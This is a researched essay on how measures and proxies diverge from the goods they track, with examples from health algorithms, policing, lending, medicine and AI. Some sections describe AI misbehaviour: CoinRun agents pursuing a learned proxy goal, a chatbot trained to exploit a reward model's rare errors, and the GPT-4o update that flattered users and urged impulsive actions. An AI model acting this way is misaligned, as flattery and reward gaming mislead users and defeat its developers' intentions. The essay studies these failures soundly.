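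Neth's way to avoid the harm of maximising a proxy was to stop when things get worse. People cannot do this if they use the proxy itself to judge whether things are getting worse.

### Why numbers earn trust

People stop checking partly because numbers are easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease "fluency", and people often use it as a guide to truth. They are more likely to believe a claim they have met before or one printed in a more legible font. The habit is partly reasonable, because people usually find it easier to follow subjects they know well, but fluency can also come from things that have no bearing on accuracy, such as the font.

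Nguyen proposes that the same habit makes metrics persuasive. Almost everyone is familiar with numbers, so a ranking is easier to absorb than a vague sense that one school's culture would suit you. People who can explain something clearly also tend to understand it, so listeners take clear explanation as a sign of knowledge. A metric is easy to explain because its makers have removed whatever would need local knowledge to interpret. On Nguyen's account, this removal makes the metric less informative but also more convincing.

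The experiments on fonts and repetition support only the first part of this argument. They concern belief in statements, and Nguyen extends the result to judgements of value. This is reasonable, but a person might well believe a ranking is accurate without wanting to climb it.

Trusting numbers too much is also unjust to people who have none to offer. A patient who says the nurses no longer have time to talk may be describing a real decline in care, but a hospital board may still give more weight to a chart of waiting times.

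### Clarity as a signal to stop

Believing a number too readily matters more when people don't go on to examine it. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that they often don't, because they take a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody has time to get to the bottom of every question that affects a decision, so people need a quick way to tell when to move on. They take confusion as a signal to keep going and clarity, the feeling that usually comes with understanding, as a signal to stop. Another philosopher, Justin Dallman, compares inquiry to a queue in which the most urgent questions come first. In those terms, a feeling of clarity sends a question to the back of the queue, where it stays open but other questions keep arriving ahead of it.

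This works well when the feeling comes from real understanding. People who understand something can sort its parts into categories, see connections, explain it and pass their understanding on. A simplified system can let its users do the same things with less effort. With England's star ratings, a newspaper reader who knew nothing about any patient's treatment could sort every hospital in the country into four groups, explain why one manager had lost a job and another had not, and tell a neighbour which hospital was better.

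Nguyen's other main example is conspiracy theories, whose inventors can make every event seem easy to explain because they don't have to be accurate. A metric can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. Nguyen compares it to an excellent pastry shop, which makes healthy eating harder although the baker intends no harm. An office may introduce a score just to handle its records, and the score will still make people feel they have understood enough.

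In Nguyen's account, even careful people are vulnerable to oversimplification, because anyone with limited time sensibly uses some rule for when to stop thinking about a question. Other writers are less charitable and attribute the appeal of oversimplification to gullibility, wishful thinking or loyalty to a group.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that scientists should ignore the feeling of understanding and ask whether their theories make good predictions. This is good advice for a research community, which has decades to test its theories, but a parent who must choose a school within days can hardly follow it. The parent could still ask one more question about the schools, even when the league table seems to settle the choice.

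Nguyen presents the stopping signal as a plausible hypothesis. It fits the research on fluency and would explain why people seem to lose interest in the information behind a ranking. A direct test would give two groups the same prose information about some hospitals, attach a score for only one group, and count how many more documents each group chose to read. The surrogation experiments measure what people decide, so they cannot show whether people decided badly because they stopped looking too soon.

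### Explicit values and attention

Once a metric becomes a person's value, it also influences what the person looks for. Nguyen's example is a businessperson who believes only money matters and immediately dismisses art and philosophy as unprofitable. The businessperson knows that concerts exist, but never spends enough time at one to find out what makes it valuable.

In a companion paper, *Value Collapse*, Nguyen argues that very explicit values discourage people from exploring. A vague value such as "a good education" leaves room for surprises. A student who enrolled to learn something useful may come to love an apparently useless subject and decide that it was part of a good education all along. If the value is a grade average, the student can tell in advance that the extra subject will not help, and can easily dismiss an experience that might have changed what they value.

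Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, has applied the idea to AI systems. She worries that a powerful system pursuing the values people can already state may keep them from developing better ones.

A measure's clarity leads people to stop an inquiry they have begun, though someone with a slight doubt about the step count might overcome this by thinking a little longer. Narrowed attention is harder to correct because it keeps people from starting to inquire. Somebody who never goes to the opera has no experience that would make them doubt the measure.

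### Audits of procedures

Organisations can stop looking at the good even when they employ people to check on it. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor cannot judge every lesson or operation, and may know little about teaching or surgery. But the auditor can examine the organisation's own system of control by checking whether the organisation has a policy, follows it and keeps records.

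Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. A university might require every department to review its courses annually, file a report and list the actions it has taken. An auditor can then confirm that every report is on file without sitting in on a class. The university passes if the reviews take place on time, even when the teaching is poor.

This resembles application capture in a single person. The university's mission statement still promises excellent teaching, and its staff may sincerely believe in it. But in practice, "excellent" now means that the procedures for checking excellence are in order.

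Power's argument is interpretive, and he does not estimate how often audits stop checking what they are meant to protect. Keeping records can also be useful in itself. A hospital that must record every drug error will probably notice a dangerous pattern sooner than one that relies on memory. But an auditor's report on either hospital may describe only the quality of its records.

### Consent, motivation and bias

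Many people choose to be captured by a measure when they buy a step counter or a language app with points and levels, because they expect the score to motivate them when their resolve fails. Nguyen accepts that this often works. A score that helps people do what they had already decided to do seems to increase their control over their lives, so it is not obvious what they have lost.

People captured by a measure may lose very little, up to a point. In the review of step counts described earlier, most of the health benefits came before about 7,000 steps a day. Someone who sits all day and becomes obsessed with reaching 7,000 will probably be healthier for it, and a philosophical account of the richness of exercise would not have got them moving. But the score keeps rising at the same rate after the benefits begin to level off. Someone captured by the count then lacks the reason to ease off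 that they would have if they were using it to improve their health.

Another defence of shared metrics is that they can make decisions fairer by restraining people's judgement, which is often biased. An admissions officer who relies on a rich, personal sense of promise may keep finding it in applicants from a familiar background. An outsider can cite a fixed test score to challenge that judgement, whatever the score leaves out. A standard basket would have similarly protected French peasants from a lord who lent in small ones.

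Defenders of metrics also object that the criticism lets managers off too lightly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply to Harris and Tayler, compares the criticism to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. On this view, leaders should answer for the results because they choose the measures and decide what to do with them. The objection is right about responsibility, especially since executives can now read about several ways to reduce surrogation, but it doesn't fully explain the cause. If a measure can by itself distort decisions, even with no bonus attached, a conscientious leader who introduces one can still cause the problem.

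### The tailoring argument

Nguyen once tried to explain the harm of capture as a loss of autonomy, and gave up that version of the argument. Everyone's values come partly from other people, and it proved difficult to say why a value from a step counter should be less one's own than a value from one's parents. The present argument concerns how well a value fits the person who holds it. It runs roughly as follows:

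1. People's lives tend to go better when their values suit their own character and circumstances.
2. They find out what suits them by living with a value for a while. Interest and enjoyment are signs that it fits, and boredom and dread are signs that it doesn't.
3. They have access to these signs, and a distant institution does not.
4. An institution needs its metric to stay the same for everyone, so individuals cannot adjust it.
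5. Someone who adopts the metric unchanged will therefore usually end up with a value that fits less well than one they had tailored.

The second step comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value from experience, much as they learn other things. Nguyen's change of goals in rock climbing is an example. Groups can learn this way too. Improvising comedians have learned to accept every suggestion and build on it, though that rule would work badly in a philosophy seminar. The writer Jane Jacobs observed that people in crowded cities come to value privacy and avoid starting conversations with strangers, while the same reserve might seem cold in a village.

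This lets Nguyen answer the objection that people consent to the metrics they adopt. Nguyen compares adopting a metric to clicking "agree" on a software licence, where the user consents but must accept all the terms or none. If the harm lies in the metric's poor fit, consenting to the metric does not remove it.

In experiments by Choi and colleagues, choosing reduced surrogation, but the managers chose the strategy, which corresponds to the good. Someone who buys a step counter has chosen a measure, and may never have worked out what they want from exercise. The two findings seem to conflict, but they are compatible if choice protects people only when it makes them think about the good.

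The argument does less to answer the objection from bias, because it concerns the values by which people run their own lives, where their own interest and boredom are relevant evidence. An admissions officer's enjoyment of an interview is poor evidence of what the applicant deserves. When a decision mainly affects someone else, it can help that the decision-maker is unable to tailor the criterion.

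Even in a person's own life, the signs can mislead. Someone learning the violin may spend two dull years on scales before playing becomes a pleasure, and a gambler may feel thoroughly engaged. Nguyen could answer that people should attend to these signs over a long period and compare several ways of living. That is reasonable, but tailoring values to oneself then takes time and some skill, and a person who is bad at it may do better with a decent ready-made value.

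Historians and sociologists have thoroughly documented the argument's fourth step, as the acre and the standard grade illustrate, but the first three rest mainly on philosophical reasoning and recognisable examples. The closest experimental support comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that managers who could adapt their measures made better decisions when conditions were changing. However, they judged decisions by the firm's strategy and did not examine whether the managers' own lives went better. To test the conclusion, researchers would have to follow people who use a metric for several years, distinguish those for whom it has replaced the good from those who keep it under control, and compare how they fare by some other standard.

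In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen brought these ideas to general readers by asking why scoring systems can make games delightful but work and school miserable. Part of the answer may be that a game's goal, though also simple and explicit, lasts only for a limited time. A chess player can care only about checkmate for an hour, then put the pieces away and go to dinner with their opponent. John and Shelley cancelled dinner for a goal that started again every morning.

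## Why do a system's own data fail to show the divergence?

People who never mistake a measure for the good it stands for may still find nothing wrong, because the records they examine come from the same system that produces the score. This can happen even if they keep asking questions after the score seems clear and audit results as well as procedures.

Sometimes a system's records contain evidence of a misfit, but nobody has made the comparison that would reveal it. In other cases no comparison would help, because the records would look the same if the proxy were tracking the good. For example, a hospital can discover that spending is a poor guide to illness if it records both spending and diagnoses, but not if it records only spending.

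### Checking a score against the proxy

Many American health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

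Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same average costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was built to predict cost, so an analyst who compared its predictions with actual costs would have had little reason to worry.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

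Both comparisons are correct because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments even when insured, and Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them.

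To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Comparing competing algorithms might not have exposed the problem either. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3 percent of patients each algorithm scored highest.

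| Trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm does best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Anyone who judges the algorithms by total costs will therefore choose the one trained to predict them, and comparing the algorithms doesn't show which outcome to judge by. The Society of Actuaries had already compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including the one in this study, by how well they predicted costs.

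The doctors who made the final decisions barely changed the result. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

This misfit was overlooked even though the hospital already had the diagnoses and laboratory results that revealed it. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

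The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. It depends partly on diagnoses, so it may still understate illness among people who see doctors less. The programme should also choose the patients whom extra care would help most, who may not be the sickest.

### When the proxy decides what gets recorded

The hospital had health records for patients with low scores as well as high ones. A police department has less to compare, because it learns about crime only where residents report it or officers are present.

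Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols, and the incidents those patrols discover become part of the data for the next decision. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled this with an urn of coloured balls. In the simplest version, one officer covers two districts, A and B:

1. The urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, with a different colour for each district.
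2. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the districts have the same amount of crime and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the officer finds a crime on every visit. The urn starts with one ball for each district, and the first three draws all happen to be A.

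| Day | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of patrolling A | District drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | – |

The probability that A gets all of the first three patrols is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and B is equally likely to get them all. The chance that one district gets all three is therefore 1/2, twice what it would be if the department tossed a fair coin each day.

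By the fourth morning, the department has recorded three new crimes in A and none in B. Its data suggest that 80 percent of crime happens in A, so it sends the officer there with 80 percent probability. If it kept to that split, about 80 percent of the crimes it found would be in A, so the forecast would match the recorded crimes even though it was wrong about how much of all crime happens there.

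More days of data do not correct this. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of two identical districts will end up with more than 90 percent of them. Starting with a long record makes the outcome less random but preserves any bias in the record. If the urn starts with 600 balls for A and 400 for B, A will keep getting about 60 percent of the patrols.

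When crime rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends almost every patrol to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other. Their theorem describes only the eventual outcome, which would take an extremely long time to reach in this example. The ratio of the second district's count to the first's doubles only when the first's count has grown about a thousandfold.

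The drift was much faster in a simulation that gradually discarded old incidents, as real software does. The simulation was based on estimates of drug use in the two parts of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded drug incidents. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7 percent of them to one area, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there.

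Residents' reports reduce the error because they can come from districts without a patrol. Suppose B has twice as much crime as A, and reports count as much as officers' discoveries. B then has 67 percent of the crime and, by the model's formula, ends up with 73 percent of the patrols. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that they don't.

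These results come from a model and simulations, so they do not establish how far any real police department has gone wrong. They do show that a department would need to log its patrols to find out, because a count of incidents alone looks the same whether A has more crime or just more patrols. The department could then divide the incidents by the visits.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction based on the same information. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the department should discard 90 percent of the incidents officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in B. When the districts have equal crime, this leaves equal numbers of incidents. The method works only if some patrols keep visiting each district. After three days in the example, the log contains no visits to B, so the department cannot calculate what officers would have found there.

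### When a model shapes the data that test it

In the urn model, patrols change what the police know about crime but not how much of it there is. But some predictions change the outcome itself. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. If the borrower then defaults, the bank's records will seem to confirm its prediction.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, called such predictions performative. They defined three terms for judging a model whose use affects its data:

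- The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that arise when that model is in use.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on the data that arise when the stable one is in use.

Optimality compares models on the data each would produce if used, while stability compares them all on the data that one of them produced. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as a judgement made in hindsight and optimality as a counterfactual claim about the data that would have resulted from a different choice.

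Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe loans. Let X be +1 for one group of borrowers and −1 for an equally large, safer group. The bank chooses a number θ and forecasts a default probability of ½ + θX. The actual probability is

½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is the difference that exists anyway and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Without any effect from forecasts, 60 percent of the riskier group would default. A forecast of 70 percent raises this to 66 percent.

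For a stable model, the forecast must match the outcome it produces. This requires θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. To find the optimal model, we need the average squared error of a model in use, which is

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25. The table compares both with a model that ignores the effect of forecasts.

| Model | θ | Error on the stable model's data | Error when in use |
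|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect | 0.10 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0.241 | 0.225 |

If a bank uses the stable model and tests all three on its own records, its current model will appear to be the best and the optimal model the worst, even though switching to the optimal model would reduce its error.

Retraining on fresh data does not help the bank discover this. If it starts with θ = 0 and repeatedly fits a new model to the latest records, θ becomes 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and settles at 0.143. Further data then no longer change the model, which the bank can reasonably take as a sign that it has finished learning.

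The word "optimal" refers only to predictive error. The optimal model forecasts that 75 percent of the riskier group will default, but only 67.5 percent do. Its forecasts are too extreme, but they make the outcomes easier to predict by pushing the riskier group towards default and the safer group away from it. A bank that cares about its customers may not want this, so performative risk is also a proxy.

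The gap between stable and optimal models can be much larger. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event is always one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly more will see the event happen about half the time, as forecast. The average squared error is about 0.25, as bad as that of any fixed forecast. A forecaster who always said 0 percent would see the event only 1 percent of the time and have an error of 0.01.

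As the two forecasts move closer together, the forecaster comes arbitrarily close to passing every test in a very broad class. Perdomo remarks that we could conclude from the data that the forecasts were not influencing events at all.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all available models. In their example, repeated retraining leads to this worst model for a range of feedback strengths. They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and cannot tell whether outsiders would find the same ideas reasonable.

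Feedback does not always have such bad effects. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the measure of error, stable and optimal models lie close together when predictions affect the data only weakly. Some predictions also fail visibly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when enough drivers follow it to congest the road. The drivers notice the traffic, but a bank gets no such warning when its forecasts help cause the defaults they predict.

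Records from a single stable model therefore cannot show what would happen under another. The bank would have to learn how borrowers respond to different forecasts, for example by using a different model for some borrowers.

### When proxy and good agree on all the data

Even a system that does not alter its data can pass every test, because the tests may contain no case where the proxy and the good differ. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained AI agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

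An agent could do perfectly in these levels by learning either to collect the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end. They could still avoid obstacles, so they had kept their skill but were using it for something other than getting the coin.

Both goals lead to the same score in every level with the coin at the end, so training on more of these levels would not have distinguished them, though a single level with the coin elsewhere could have. The training reward was also correct throughout, since the agents received it for getting the coin, and the misfit was between the coin and what they had learned to pursue.

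Usually the data contain a few cases where proxy and good disagree, but too few to affect an average. Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's responses from 0 to 1. It is exactly right about all ordinary responses, the best of which are worth 0.8. One response in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that is worth nothing, and the model gives it a score of 1. The average error is

1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001,

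which looks excellent. But a chatbot trained to get the highest score will always give the unusual response. It therefore falls 0.8 short of the best response, the largest regret possible.

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) proved general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For any limit above zero that developers set on average error, there are sets of training data for which a reward model can stay within the limit and still lead to high regret. If the data cover every option, a low enough error does guarantee low regret, but it may have to be extremely low. In the example, if the model stays exactly right about ordinary responses, its average error must fall below 0.00008 before the best ordinary response outscores the worthless one.

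Like the auditor's random sample, a test on 1,000 new responses would probably miss the problem, since there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them would be unusual in this way. Unlike the CoinRun levels, these data do contain the evidence, and someone who read the high-scoring responses would find it quickly.

### When the good shows itself late

German foresters could not have learned from the first crop of spruce how the second would grow. Organisations that make faster decisions face a similar but shorter delay. A bank may learn within weeks, from a customer's complaint, that a card payment was fraudulent, but a clinic may wait years to learn whether it judged a patient's risk correctly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its known outcome the blind period.

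During the blind period, an organisation can still watch the inputs to its decisions. Suppose half of a bank's loan applicants have salaried jobs and half are freelancers. In the past, 2 percent of the salaried applicants and 10 percent of the freelancers defaulted. Two different things might change:

| Change | Salaried applicants | Defaults, salaried | Defaults, freelance | Visible before loans fall due? |
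|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% | 10% | – |
| More freelancers apply | 20% | 2% | 10% | Yes |
| Salaried jobs become insecure | 50% | 12% | 10% | No |

If more freelancers apply, the bank sees the change at once, but its predictions for each group are as good as before. If salaried jobs become insecure, its predictions for salaried applicants become badly wrong, yet the application forms look the same as last year's. The scores also look the same, since the model calculates them from the forms, so no test that uses only forms and scores can detect the change.

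Some monitoring software estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. In this example, the model still gives salaried applicants a 2 percent chance of default, so the software would estimate that 98 percent of their loans will be repaid. The true figure is 88 percent. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same, and that assumption is what needs checking.

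Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, introducing artificial changes and hiding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of monitoring methods detected every change that affected the inputs but missed changes that affected only the relation between inputs and fraud. The experiment deliberately kept the inputs fixed in those cases, so the result confirms the logic but doesn't show how often such changes happen. They are a particular concern with fraud because criminals try to make their payments look ordinary.

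The evidence eventually arrives, unless the bank stops collecting it. By then the bank may have approved thousands more loans, and it may also have replaced the model. If it releases a new model every month and learns the outcomes after six months, it will always be judging a model it no longer uses.

Delay can also matter when the proxy responds quickly. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that ranked content by engagement. Clicks rose while the quality of visits and users' trust declined, and the operators noticed only after several weeks. Pandey does not name the system or give figures for the decline, so this is weak evidence. But the account is plausible, because clicks arrive within seconds, whereas someone who is slowly losing interest may not leave for months.

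### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these problems occurred together when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company came to release it.

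OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover things like whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

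Before the release, the company had evidence from several sources:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The expert testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results and favourable user data because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

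The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. If people like flattery, adding their ratings to the training will encourage it, and the change will look like an improvement in a trial that measures whether they like the result. The health algorithm passed a similar test when analysts compared its predicted costs with actual costs.

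*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission, in its first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who enjoys hearing that quitting a job on impulse is a brave idea may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret the decision months later, but the rating records only the enjoyment.

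The sycophancy was detectable before the release. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made this work part of its release process. A test that gave the model bad plans and counted how often it praised them would probably have shown the change. But a short trial could not have measured the longer-term effects on people who relied on the chatbot for personal advice, whatever questions it included.

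It is less clear how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time. OpenAI says in hindsight that it should have paid closer attention. But its account omits how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped every release that felt slightly off might release very little.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and honesty, could now block a release, as other safety risks could. The company committed to acting on such concerns even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.

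## What can reveal a misfit or limit its harm?

A strong check uses evidence that the proxy did not help to produce, which OpenAI's user trial did not use. Some of the clearest examples come from medicine, where researchers can compare a convenient measurement with the number of deaths.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, were more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, which doctors could confirm with a portable recorder, and it seemed reasonable to expect that patients who took the drugs would live longer. The manufacturers of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them in April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia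 Suppression Trial*).

Medical researchers use the term surrogate endpoint for a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Here the surrogate was the number of extra beats and the outcome was survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether improving one improved the other:

1. Researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.
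2. They looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine. By the end of March 1989 they had tried this with 2,309 patients and succeeded with 1,727.
3. They randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to receive either an active drug or a placebo.
4. They counted the deaths in each group.

The comparison therefore included only patients for whom a drug had already worked, as judged by the surrogate. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

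| Outcome | Active drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

There was about one extra death for every 22 patients on the drugs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. An independent safety board saw the interim figures on April 11, and the investigators stopped both drugs that month. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

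The trial continued with moricizine, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that researchers changed the rules to recruit patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia. They stopped this part early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

A doctor treating such patients could hardly have noticed the harm. The recordings showed fewer extra beats, and a death looked like the result of heart disease, since about 3 percent of similar patients died within ten months without the drugs. The excess deaths became visible only by comparison with a placebo group.

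A doctor who chose drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats on the recordings could also have passed over one that saved lives. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival in patients of this kind, apparently not by suppressing those beats.

People still disagree about what the trial proves. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the result for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with other heart conditions. Philosophers usually conclude from the trial that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's view that the episode was instead a massive case of bias from the drug industry's financial interests. Maloney's account gives this view some support, since advertisements in medical journals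 had played down the drugs' tendency to cause arrhythmias. But marketing mainly explains why so many people took the drugs, not why their doctors saw no warning in the recordings.

### What makes a surrogate valid?

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes. Under this definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate therefore has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. For heart recordings to meet this definition in CAST, two patients with the same recording would have had to have the same risk of death, whether or not they were taking a drug.

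Even this condition is hard to check within one trial. Random assignment makes the drug and placebo groups alike at the start, but the recording comes later. Patients in the two groups who have the same recording may therefore differ in other ways that affect survival.

Statisticians use the term surrogate paradox for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes outcomes worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways this can happen:

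- **Another route.** The drug does harm that does not pass through the surrogate.
- **A common cause.** Something else, such as a badly scarred heart, produces both the extra beats and the deaths.
- **Different patients.** Suppose a drug suppresses extra beats in 70 of 100 patients, for whom they were harmless, and causes them in the other 30, for whom they are dangerous. The average recording improves and more people die.

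In CAST, a drug had suppressed the extra heartbeats of everyone in the comparison, so the excess deaths probably came from some other effect of the drugs. The final report could not identify the mechanism. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes VanderWeele's suggestion to ask how likely each of these problems is before relying on a surrogate. The answers depend on judgement, and a doctor in 1985 might well have judged all three unlikely.

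Evidence from many trials is more reliable. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain that a surrogate can predict how patients will fare even if a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on the outcome that matters. Some patients with operable breast cancer have no detectable cancer left by the time of surgery, which doctors call a complete response. At any given time, these patients had less than half the risk of a relapse or other serious event compared with patients who had no complete response. But across 12 randomised trials, differences in treatments' effects on complete responses explained only 3 percent of the variation in their effects on such events.

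Doctors' reactions to the surrogate may partly explain this gap. If doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, patients who began with a weaker drug may catch up. The surrogate would then predict poorly even if it had been a true link between treatment and survival.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care judges this kind of evidence by R², the share of variation explained, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. It counts a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72, and as invalid if the upper end is at most 0.49. The last column below applies these thresholds to Buyse and colleagues' figures.

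| Surrogate and outcome | Trials | R² across trials (95% interval) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response for later events, breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | Invalid |
| Survival without disease for overall survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | Uncertain |
| Survival without progression for overall survival, advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) | Highly reliable |
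| The same, later analysis | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) | Uncertain |

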